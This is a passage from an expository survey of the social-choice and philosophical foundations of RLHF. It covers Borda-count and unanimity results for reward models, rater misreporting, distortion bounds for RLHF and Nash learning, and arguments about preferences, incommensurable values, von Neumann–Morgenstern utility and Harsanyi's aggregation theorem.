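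The theorem also applies to each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns from many prompts at once. If raters disagree in the same way about thousands of similar prompts, the reward model can still learn how often each kind of answer wins from one label per pair. To the extent that it treats those prompts alike, it is again fitting pooled win rates, and the Borda theorem applies. Xiao and colleagues have therefore shown that RLHF respects the labels it receives for a single prompt, which is a weaker result than respecting the majority of a population.

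For developers who do collect several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair first and training only on the winners. If every rater ranks all the answers and each answer has its own score, this ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. The method satisfies unanimity and always gives the top score to an answer that beats all the others, but it treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as one of 99 to 1.

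A language model can give different answers on different occasions, so picking a single winner may not be the right aim. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if three of five raters prefer one answer and two prefer the other, a fairer system would give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. With more than two answers, probabilities can match every pairwise win rate in this way only if the win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

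### How a restricted score can reverse a unanimous preference

Suppose every rater prefers answer A to answer B, and each rater's preferences are transitive. Any rater who prefers B to a third answer must also prefer A to that answer. A therefore has at least as high a win rate as B against every third answer, and it wins every direct comparison with B, so its Borda count is higher. Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, training therefore preserves unanimous preferences.

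That guarantee can fail when a reward model can't set each answer's score independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score each answer as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, where training adjusts only the weights. They assume that each rater also judges answers by a weighted sum of the same features, but with their own weights. Even so, they prove that training with the standard loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can produce a model that ranks an answer below one that every rater thinks is worse.

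A small version of their construction shows how this happens. Three raters compare four answers that differ in detail and warmth. The first two raters value an answer at its detail plus three times its warmth. The third dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. If every rater labels every pair, the best-fitting weights are about 0.34 for detail and 0.19 for warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Trained score |
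|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All three raters prefer Z to Y, but Z gets the lower score. The raters split two to one on the other five pairs, and those pairs largely determine the weights. Y and Z are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the model's loss.

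The reward model applies the same weights to answers it has never seen, so a mistake of 0.002 between two nearly identical answers can become a larger one between other answers. For example, an answer with detail of −1 and warmth of 0.5 is better than Y for every rater, by 0.5 for the first two and by 1 for the third, yet it would score about 0.24 below Y. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers well beyond the ones that raters compared, so a small error in training could matter more later.

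Most reward models adjust their whole network in training, not only the last set of weights, which makes them more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the same failure can occur even with some extra flexibility. It can occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or when it is computed by a simple neural network of any fixed width, with limits on the size of its weights. Their counterexamples need more answers as the model grows. For a polynomial of degree $d$ they use $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is four for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current chatbots. These results don't establish how often a trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

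Unanimous preferences may be rare when there are many raters, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters instead. An answer that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another should score higher, and with only three principles such agreement should be fairly common.

### Repairs for the unanimity failure

Ge and colleagues study reward models that score each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features. They first try penalising the model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. If some weights reproduce every majority preference, minimising this loss finds them. But the resulting model can reverse a unanimous preference, and they prove that the same is true for every rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair. Xiao and colleagues get a better result from essentially the same loss because they give each answer its own score.

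Ge and colleagues propose a rule that does satisfy both conditions. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that match every unanimous preference. From these, it selects rankings whose top answer beats the most rivals by majority vote, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of answers, so 100,000 answers would need on the order of ten billion calculations. They present the rule as a theoretical result and have not tried to show that it outperforms RLHF.

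Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of loss and change the data. When an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, a comparison matters only through the difference between the two answers' features. The direction of that difference determines who prefers which answer, and its length affects how much the comparison influences the weights. In the table, W and Y are 200 times as far apart as Y and Z. Disagreement among raters keeps the weights small, because large weights increase the loss on disputed pairs. With the weights limited in this way, training mainly fits differences that are long or common.

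Standard training provably respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about unseen answers, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two voters have different weights. With data this symmetrical, how well a set of weights fits a voter depends only on its size and on the angle between it and that voter's own weights. If the weights get a unanimous preference wrong, the developer can rotate them closer to every voter's weights at once, which reduces the loss for each voter.

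Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the differences vary in length. A developer can rescale each difference to the same length, but even coverage may require giving rare comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest this reweighting but do not work out or test a method. Reweighting looks hard for a real language model, because its internal state has thousands of dimensions and ordinary answers are unlikely to differ evenly in all of them.

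Even with ideal data, training can go against majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If two groups of raters have different weights, strict majority rule would switch from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the first group's share fell below 50%, and a compromise may often be better.

### Why raters may gain by misreporting

Raters may also have a reason to label dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward voters for misreporting their preferences, a problem well known in voting theory.

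In the example with A, B and C, honest labels put B first, although 60% of raters prefer A. If those raters all falsely label C as better than B, B's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and A comes first with 0.6. A needs only slightly more than a third of its supporters, or 20% of all raters, to misreport in this way.

The other 40% like A least, so they might respond by also falsely labeling C as better than B. C then beats B every time, and its average win rate rises to 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. C gets the top score, although every rater really prefers B to C.

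Switching to another voting rule wouldn't remove the incentive entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, any rule that picks a single winner from rankings either has a dictator or sometimes rewards misreporting.

Dai and Fleisig think misreporting is a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are many possible answers and the result is a scoring function, not a single winner. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems. Their view seems right for paid raters, who see few comparisons, don't know how others are voting and have little stake in the outcome. Misreporting is a greater concern when the labels come from a product's own users, as in the college example, because the resulting chatbot affects them and an organised group could agree on how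 to vote.

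## Mathematical results on strength of preference and average welfare

Even when every rater is honest, a preference label records only which answer the rater prefers, not how much the choice matters to them. A developer who wants to maximize users' average benefit needs to know both.

### Equal labels from unequal stakes

Suppose that, in the college example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, each of the 80% of users from high-income families gains 1 unit of welfare from an answer that isn't about the Pell Grant, each of the other 20% gains 10 from an answer about the grant, and nobody gains anything from the answer they like less. The grant answer is then worth 2.0 on average and the other answer 0.8. But the grant answer loses 80% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry training scores it 1.39 lower.

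If the low-income students gained only 1 from the grant answer, its average value would fall to 0.2, but the labels would be the same. No method that uses only the labels can choose correctly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed procedure that turns unlimited comparisons into scores, there is some population for which the scores fail to follow average utility, where utility measures how much a person gains from an answer.

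They also give a condition under which training orders answers by average utility. Each rater's departures from the average must be independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, as when raters share an opinion and differ only by random noise. The college example violates this condition because users differ far more in how they value the grant answer than the other one.

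If raters reported their gains as numbers (cardinal feedback), fitting scores to those numbers by least squares would recover the averages. But Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat the average as obviously the right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### When wavering reveals strength

The discussion so far assumes that each user always chooses the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user's choices can vary, but they vary less when more is at stake. If the gains in the college example are used as scores, a high-income student picks the other answer 73% of the time, while a low-income student picks the grant answer in all but one of every 22,000 choices. A developer who could collect enough independent choices from one student could work out that student's gain from the odds.

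The method fails when each label comes from a different student. The grant answer then wins 41.5% of the pooled comparisons, but it would win the same share if every student had a mild preference of 0.34 for the other answer. The grant answer is better by 1.2 on average in the mixed population and worse by 0.34 in the uniform one, yet no number of labels, with one per student, would distinguish the two populations.

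Making a strong preference stronger barely changes the win rate, because the logistic curve flattens out. Raising the low-income students' gain from 3 to 10 raises the average value of the grant answer from 0.6 to 2.0, but its win rate rises only from 40.6% to 41.5%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that pooling different people's preferences would do no harm if the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with its utility, since win rates would then track average utility.

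### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure how much this loss of information can reduce average utility. They assume that each user's utility $u$ for each answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the user picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow utility, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ that set the penalty for drift in the training objective. At $\beta=5$, a user picks the better answer 99.3% of the time when the two utilities are 1 and 0, and 73% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

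The distortion of a training method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}$$

with unlimited comparisons. The symbol $\sup$ means that the ratio is for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

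If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At $\beta=5$ this is about 2.53.

The college example comes very close to this limit. Dividing the gains by ten, to 1 and 0.1, puts them on the required scale. At $\beta=5$ the high-income students pick the answer they prefer only 62% of the time, and the grant answer wins 50.07% of comparisons. If the low-income share is just under 20%, the win rate is exactly 50%. Suppose also that there are 1,000 possible answers and only one mentions the grant. High-income students gain 0.1 from each of the other 999, and low-income students gain nothing from them. The labels then split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so the data don't distinguish the grant answer from the rest. A method can only guess, and it will almost always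 choose an answer worth 0.08 on average when one worth 0.20 was available, a ratio of about 2.5.

If each user gives several comparisons, an elaborate method might find the grant answer from patterns in each user's choices. But the bound still holds for RLHF, Nash learning, and any other method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer by a majority.

### Bounds for RLHF and Nash learning

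Nash learning trains a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any permitted rival. Its distortion exactly equals the general lower bound, and the proof is short. Gölz and colleagues replace the logistic curve with straight lines that bound it. For any two answers, or any two models that produce them,

$$p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

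where $p(x\succ y)$ is the pooled win rate and $\bar u$ is average utility. The $\tfrac14$ is the slope of the logistic curve at its steepest point, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Let $x$ be the Nash-trained model and $y$ the model with the highest average utility. Since $x$ wins at least half the time, the left side is zero or more, so $\bar u(y)/\bar u(x)$ is at most $\tfrac14/\ell$, which is the lower bound again.

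The argument for RLHF has to use the average win rate (the Borda count) as an intermediate step and applies the straight-line bound twice, so it gives only the square of that figure.

| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.53 at $\beta=5$ | At least 2.53 at $\beta=5$ |
| Nash learning | 2.53 at $\beta=5$ | 2.53 at $\beta=5$ |
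| RLHF | Above 2.53 and at most 6.42 at $\beta=5$; at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$; no finite bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently |

The limit on drift makes RLHF's guarantee much worse because the answers that dominate the comparisons may be ones that the language model hardly ever produces. Suppose $\beta=5$ and there are three answers. For 97.5% of users, C has utility 1, A has 0.2 and B has 0. For the other 2.5%, B has utility 1 and both A and C have 0. The average utility of A is 0.195 and that of B is only 0.025, but B beats C 3.1% of the time and A beats C 3.0% of the time. If C appears in the comparisons 400 times as often as A or B, the win rates against C largely determine the scores, and B scores higher than A. This does no harm if the model can produce C, which is the best answer and has the highest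 score. But if the starting model gives C an extremely small probability, the limit on drift keeps C rare, which leaves only A and B as practical options. RLHF then favors B, which has about an eighth of A's average utility.

The example requires a large mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the starting model produces. Developers mostly avoid this mismatch when they sample their comparisons from the model being trained. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be when the two match exactly, so the exponential result does not establish how much distortion the usual procedure causes.

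### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These figures are for the worst possible population, and none of them measures a deployed chatbot. They also depend on $\beta$, which nobody observes directly. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if a user picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the guarantee for Nash learning is about 2.34. They consider this quite reasonable for a worst case.

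The loss in average utility can be much smaller with real preferences than in the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took people's ratings of four coffees as their utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and used held-out ratings to measure how well each method served different groups of drinkers. For the group that Nash learning served worst, the ratio of best achievable to actual average utility averaged 1.28. However, four coffees leave little room for a bad choice, and a chatbot has far more possible answers.

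Survey data suggest that the order of the answers is less reliable. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated utilities for groups of respondents to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the response options as competing answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the winner for 9%. Average utility doesn't depend on how often an option appears, so in each of those cases at least one of the Borda rankings must differ from the ranking by average utility. The estimates assume a particular link between choice shares and utility, and assumptions of this kind are in dispute.

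When win rates and average welfare rank options differently, win rates tend to favour compromises. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over depth of support, and mention the old complaint that it favours bland options. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium summaries, but the medium summary has the highest win rate, at 50.3% against each rival.

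### What developers can learn about groups of raters

Single anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to discover groups of raters and estimate each group's preferences separately, which would otherwise be one solution. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The pairs would split the same way if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though the compromise answer is B in the first population and A in the second. A ranking of all three answers by each rater would distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, states that identifying hidden rater types in general requires rankings of three or more answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly cites work by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues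 as a reason to collect richer feedback than pairs.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers raters who must choose between two answers even when they have no preference. A 50–50 split could then come from two firmly opposed camps or from indifferent people picking at random, and a developer might reasonably want a different chatbot in each case. The paper proves that forced anonymous choices cannot support decisions that depend on which case holds, and it studies what becomes possible when raters may abstain. An abstention is still ambiguous, because the rater may find the two answers equally good or impossible to compare.

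In the college example, single labels could not distinguish the mixed population from the uniform one with a mild shared preference, but knowing only which pairs of labels came from the same person makes this possible. If each student chose twice, independently, both labels would favour the grant answer for 17% of students in the uniform population and 26% in the mixed one. The mixed figure is higher because the low-income students choose that answer every time. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how widely raters' preferences vary, and correct DPO for this variation. In a small simulation, standard DPO favoured compromise answers, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility. The correction is only approximate, and real raters who remember their first choice would not make the second independently.

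Under Bradley–Terry, if every type of rater labels every pair, training only on the pairs where all the types agree recovers the average utility exactly. Because the raters' probabilities multiply, the log-odds of a unanimous vote for one answer over a unanimous vote for the other equal the sum of the individual utility gaps. Suppose a panel has four high-income students and one low-income student, with the original gains of 1 and 10 for their preferred answers. The sum is $10-4=6$, and dividing by five gives 1.2, the difference between the average values of 2.0 and 0.8.

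Keeping only unanimous votes would discard nearly all the data, because this panel would be unanimous only about once in 190 votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any loss function that trains the language model directly on the labels and is guaranteed to find the right answer eventually must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids discarding these pairs, but requires more training and storage.

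The researchers tested the unanimity method on prompts and answers from HH-RLHF, using three types of simulated rater who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by average utility, and the unanimity method raised this to 93.9%. For language models trained directly on the labels, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get unanimous labels, the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with people. The impossibility theorem is compatible with getting most pairs right, as the ordinary reward model did without unanimous labels.

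Developers often know something about their users, such as their settings or past conversations. Brodkey and colleagues use one comparison per user and a list of known, possibly overlapping groups to train a single model that can respond differently to different groups. Every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than without groups. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. With the coffee ratings, average distortion for the worst-served group fell from 1.28 to 1.08.

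Giving different answers to different users can also produce a higher average gain than the best single answer. In the college example, showing the grant information only to low-income students gives an average gain of 2.8, compared with 2.0 for showing it to everyone.

### The same problem with a single rater

This can happen even with a single rater. Suppose a model can answer in a direct or a careful style but can't tell in advance which prompts are hard. On 80% of prompts, the direct answer is better by 1 because it is shorter. On the other 20%, the careful answer is better by 10 because it is correct. Even if the rater never makes a mistake, the careful style loses 80% of comparisons despite being worth more on average. The arithmetic is the same as in the college example, with prompts in place of students.

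Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat training as teaching a model which of its existing strategies to apply to which prompts, and assume far more prompts than strategies. Under these assumptions, for any starting model and any training method, some set of utilities exists for which even perfect, unlimited comparisons lead to a result far from the best achievable. The gap grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This is again a worst case, and the picture of training is deliberately simple.

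Noise in pairwise labels may not be enough to recover strength of preference. A developer would have to know how the noise relates to strength of preference, and some plausible relations don't help. For example, if the chance of choosing an answer is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities, people choose the better answer two-thirds of the time whether the answers are worth 0.2 and 0.1 or 1 and 0.5.

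Zhao and colleagues tested whether preference labels penalise careful work. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, one of which backtracked to check its own steps. An AI model acting as the rater preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Labels could therefore penalise the careful style, although a human rater might choose differently.

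*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing between whole models. One model may be better than another on some prompts and worse on others, and ordinal labels don't show which improvements matter more, so no method that relies on them can always select the model people would most prefer. The researchers tracked 100 test examples through a DPO run and found that performance on some got steadily worse. Training was making trade-offs between prompts without data on which trade-offs people wanted.

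A small amount of cardinal feedback can greatly reduce distortion. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues showing that distortion can stay below a fixed constant, however many options there are, with a number of cardinal questions that grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of options. Raters could flag especially bad answers or say how large an improvement is. The result assumes that replies track utility, which real raters' replies may not.

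### Whether gains can be compared between people

Many economists would object that the figures of 10 and 1 have no common unit. A person's choices, even between gambles, determine their utilities only up to a change of scale. Multiplying one student's utilities by ten would change the average without changing any of that student's choices. Distortion is therefore meaningful only if different people's utilities can be compared.

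The model of Gölz and colleagues assumes that every user has the same $\beta$, so a user who chooses more consistently counts as having stronger preferences. This is a substantial assumption, because someone who is merely decisive, or who reads more carefully, would get more weight than someone who cares just as much but wavers.

The objection is weaker against the result of Zhao and colleagues, which requires only comparing one person's gains on different prompts. People make such comparisons whenever they accept a small, frequent inconvenience to avoid a rare disaster.

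Ordinal training also involves comparing people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when each rater chooses consistently, an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile ranks in the raters' own orderings. Moving an answer from the bottom of one person's list to the top therefore counts exactly as much as the same move on anyone else's, even if one person's college place depends on the answer and the other risks only a moment of boredom. Few people would defend giving those two moves equal weight.

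An alternative to the average is to judge an answer by how well it serves whoever it serves worst. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, comparisons cannot support this rule even with a separate reward model for each type of rater. Adding 5 to all of one type's scores fits the labels equally well but can change which type appears worst served. A weighted average still ranks the answers in the same order after such a shift. They regard the choice of weights as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

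Some decisions need only a rough comparison. In the college example, the grant answer is better on average whenever a low-income student gains more than four times as much from it as a high-income student gains from the alternative. A developer could be confident that the ratio is above four without knowing whether it is 10 or 50.

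## Philosophical arguments about preferences, values and a common scale

Philosophers dispute two assumptions behind the college example: that students prefer the answers that do them good, and that each student's gains can be measured on one scale.

### How preferences come apart from values

A rater may prefer the worse answer out of ignorance, for example by choosing a confident explanation with an error they can't spot. They may also prefer it out of habit, because it uses a format they are used to. In both cases the rater would probably accept a correction, so the label was wrong by their own values.

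Adaptation is harder to correct. People with few options often come to want only what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made similar arguments about people who have adjusted to deprivation. A low-income student who no longer thinks college is possible might prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant. That preference could be sincere and stable, so asking the student again wouldn't expose the problem.

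In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised the assumption that people choose what is best for themselves. People who act from what he called commitment choose an option because they think it is right, even though they expect it to be worse for them. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, quotes his view that choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration. For example, a student might prefer a chatbot that refuses to write students' essays, even though they would gain from one that agreed to. Their label is good evidence of their values but not of their welfare. Commitment is therefore a problem when labels are used to maximise average welfare, whereas adaptation is a problem both then and when labels are used to learn values.

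### The case for role-specific standards

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject four claims that they think most AI alignment work takes for granted.

The first claim is that people act roughly as if they were maximising a score, and that their preferences capture their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a preference only ranks two options, without the reason for the ranking. They suggest that people judge options by separate standards, such as honesty or humour, trade these off where they can, and then choose. A preference label records only the choice. If one rater prefers a blunt answer because it is honest and another prefers it because it is short, they give the same label but may disagree about a long, honest answer.

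The second claim is that rational agents maximise expected utility, so AI systems should too. The reply is that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences, and that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

The third claim is that an AI system serves a person well by satisfying their preferences. But preferences change. When they change through learning, a developer can aim for what the person would want if better informed. That standard doesn't help when someone's values change because they took up an art or became addicted to a product. The later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones, so the developer needs another standard for deciding which changes to support.

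The last claim is that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the result depends on what developers ask. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but a judgement that considered law and morality could be different. And if most raters don't recognise certain antisemitic tropes, giving every rater equal weight will produce a harmful system. Developers could instead give more weight to the people it would harm.

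They propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's role and that the people it affects would negotiate. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, respect the user's values as well as their immediate requests, and refuse to harm others. They think RLHF already works partly this way, because developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they personally prefer.

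This proposal changes how to interpret a label more than how to train on it. If raters are applying a standard of truthfulness, they can be wrong about an answer even when their preferences are settled. Developers still have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for less harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks, such as grocery shopping or mathematics homework, where people readily make such trade-offs, but they object to using one for a general assistant.

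They argue that people will find it easier to agree on standards than on a ranking of all outcomes. That is plausible for clear cases, such as refusing to help with violence. But two people can agree that an assistant should be honest and kind and still disagree about which of two answers is better.

### Whether all values share a scale

Having several values doesn't by itself rule out a common scale. Most people would agree that a slightly kinder tone can't make up for a dangerous medical error. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz's version concerns a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist:

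1. Neither career is better than the other for this person.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers had been equally good, the improved legal career would have been better than the musical one. So the original careers were not equally good.

Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but argues that they can still be compared. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

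Chang argues for parity by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step along the series can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable to Michelangelo too. Critics have likened this to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap.

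Other philosophers doubt that incommensurable options exist. One career may be better even if no one can tell which. John Broome argues that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that the careers are a borderline case. Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts parity and defines two options as on a par when it is rational to prefer either one.

These views imply different things about raters who disagree. If the comparison is hard because the raters lack knowledge, more information might show that one group is right. If the answers are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, both groups may be reasonable, and the win rate measures only how many people have each preference.

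### What a forced choice does to such a case

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent. Answer A sets out the financial consequences, and answer B helps the user think about what they owe their parent. Answer A+ is A with a small error corrected. Raters think neither A nor B is better, and they think the same about A+ and B. The interface makes them choose, and they split evenly on both pairs. When they compare A+ with A, 95% choose A+.

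If raters compare the three pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives A+ a score of about 0.66, B a score of 0 and A a score of −0.66:

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ against B | 50% | 66% |
| B against A | 50% | 66% |

No scores can match the raters' choices, because B would need the same score as both A and A+, which would make A and A+ equal. Training therefore gives B a score between the two, although no rater thinks that B is better than A or worse than A+. If $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, reinforcement learning on these scores would roughly double the odds of A+ relative to B.

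Letting raters declare a tie wouldn't help if each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, because the totals would be the same. Letting them say they can't compare the answers, and leaving out those pairs, would remove the misleading labels. But the reward model would still give B a score, based on what it had learned from other prompts.

Developers could also turn the small-improvement argument into a test. If A and B were equally good and raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula, A+ would beat B as often as it beats A, 95% of the time. A result near 50% would suggest that A and B are incommensurable but wouldn't prove it, because raters may find it harder to compare answers that differ in many ways.

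Sen defends the view that choosing any option is justified if it is no worse than the others. On this view, giving one user A+ does no wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, however, are concerned about systems that reliably steer people towards particular careers or ways of organising society before those people have formed a preference. This concern is serious for advice about how to live, but much less so for the tone of an email.

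### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The main argument for a common scale starts from preferences between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A)\ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,u(h_i)$$

where $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $h_i$. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. Give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7. The theorem doesn't assume that values share a scale, but derives one from choices. It also suits language models, because their answers vary and choosing between two models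 is therefore like choosing between two gambles.

Critics most often reject the axiom of completeness, which requires a person choosing between two options to prefer one or be indifferent. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) distinguish indifference from having no preference at all. They note that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962.

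Defenders of completeness reply that gaps in preferences can leave a person worse off. Someone with the improved legal career might swap it for the musical career, since neither is better, and then swap that for the original legal career for the same reason. They end up with a worse version of the career they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. The rule works in this example, though it requires the person to remember past options. This suggests that completeness is more a convenience than a requirement of reason.

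A goal that includes a limit can violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model whose average rate of harmful answers is at most 1%. Model A scores 5 for helpfulness and never gives harmful answers. Model B scores 10 but gives harmful answers 2% of the time, so the developer prefers A. Now suppose that half of all requests go to a third model, which refuses everything. If A handles the other half, average helpfulness is 2.5. If B does, average helpfulness is 5 and the harm rate is 1%, so the developer now prefers B, a reversal that independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a formal example and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

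Experiments also find that people violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues point out that people can have coherent goals and pursue them badly, so these violations don't refute the axioms as rules for forming goals.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

John Harsanyi extended the argument to groups in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the four axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group respects unanimous preferences. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

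$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, because preferences between gambles carry more information than the rankings Arrow considered. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that people who didn't know which member of the group they would be should give each position the same probability. But equal weights have no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare utilities between people.

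Critics often object to requiring that the group's preferences satisfy independence. The economist Peter Diamond gave the standard counterexample in 1967. Suppose two students need a scholarship equally and only one can have it. If giving it to either student is equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first student outright. Many people think the coin toss is fairer.

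A defender of the axioms can count "won fairly" and "won by favouritism" as different outcomes, which removes the violation. But if defenders can redescribe outcomes whenever an axiom fails, the axioms rule out very little.

Harsanyi's theorem describes a possible aim for RLHF, but standard training on pooled labels instead ranks answers by Borda count, which can produce a different ranking from any chosen weighted sum of utilities. The theorem also does not apply to people whose preferences are incomplete, since they have no utility functions to add up.

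### Whether a reward can express every goal

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and suggested that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities. They argued that a single signal can represent several objectives by weighting them.

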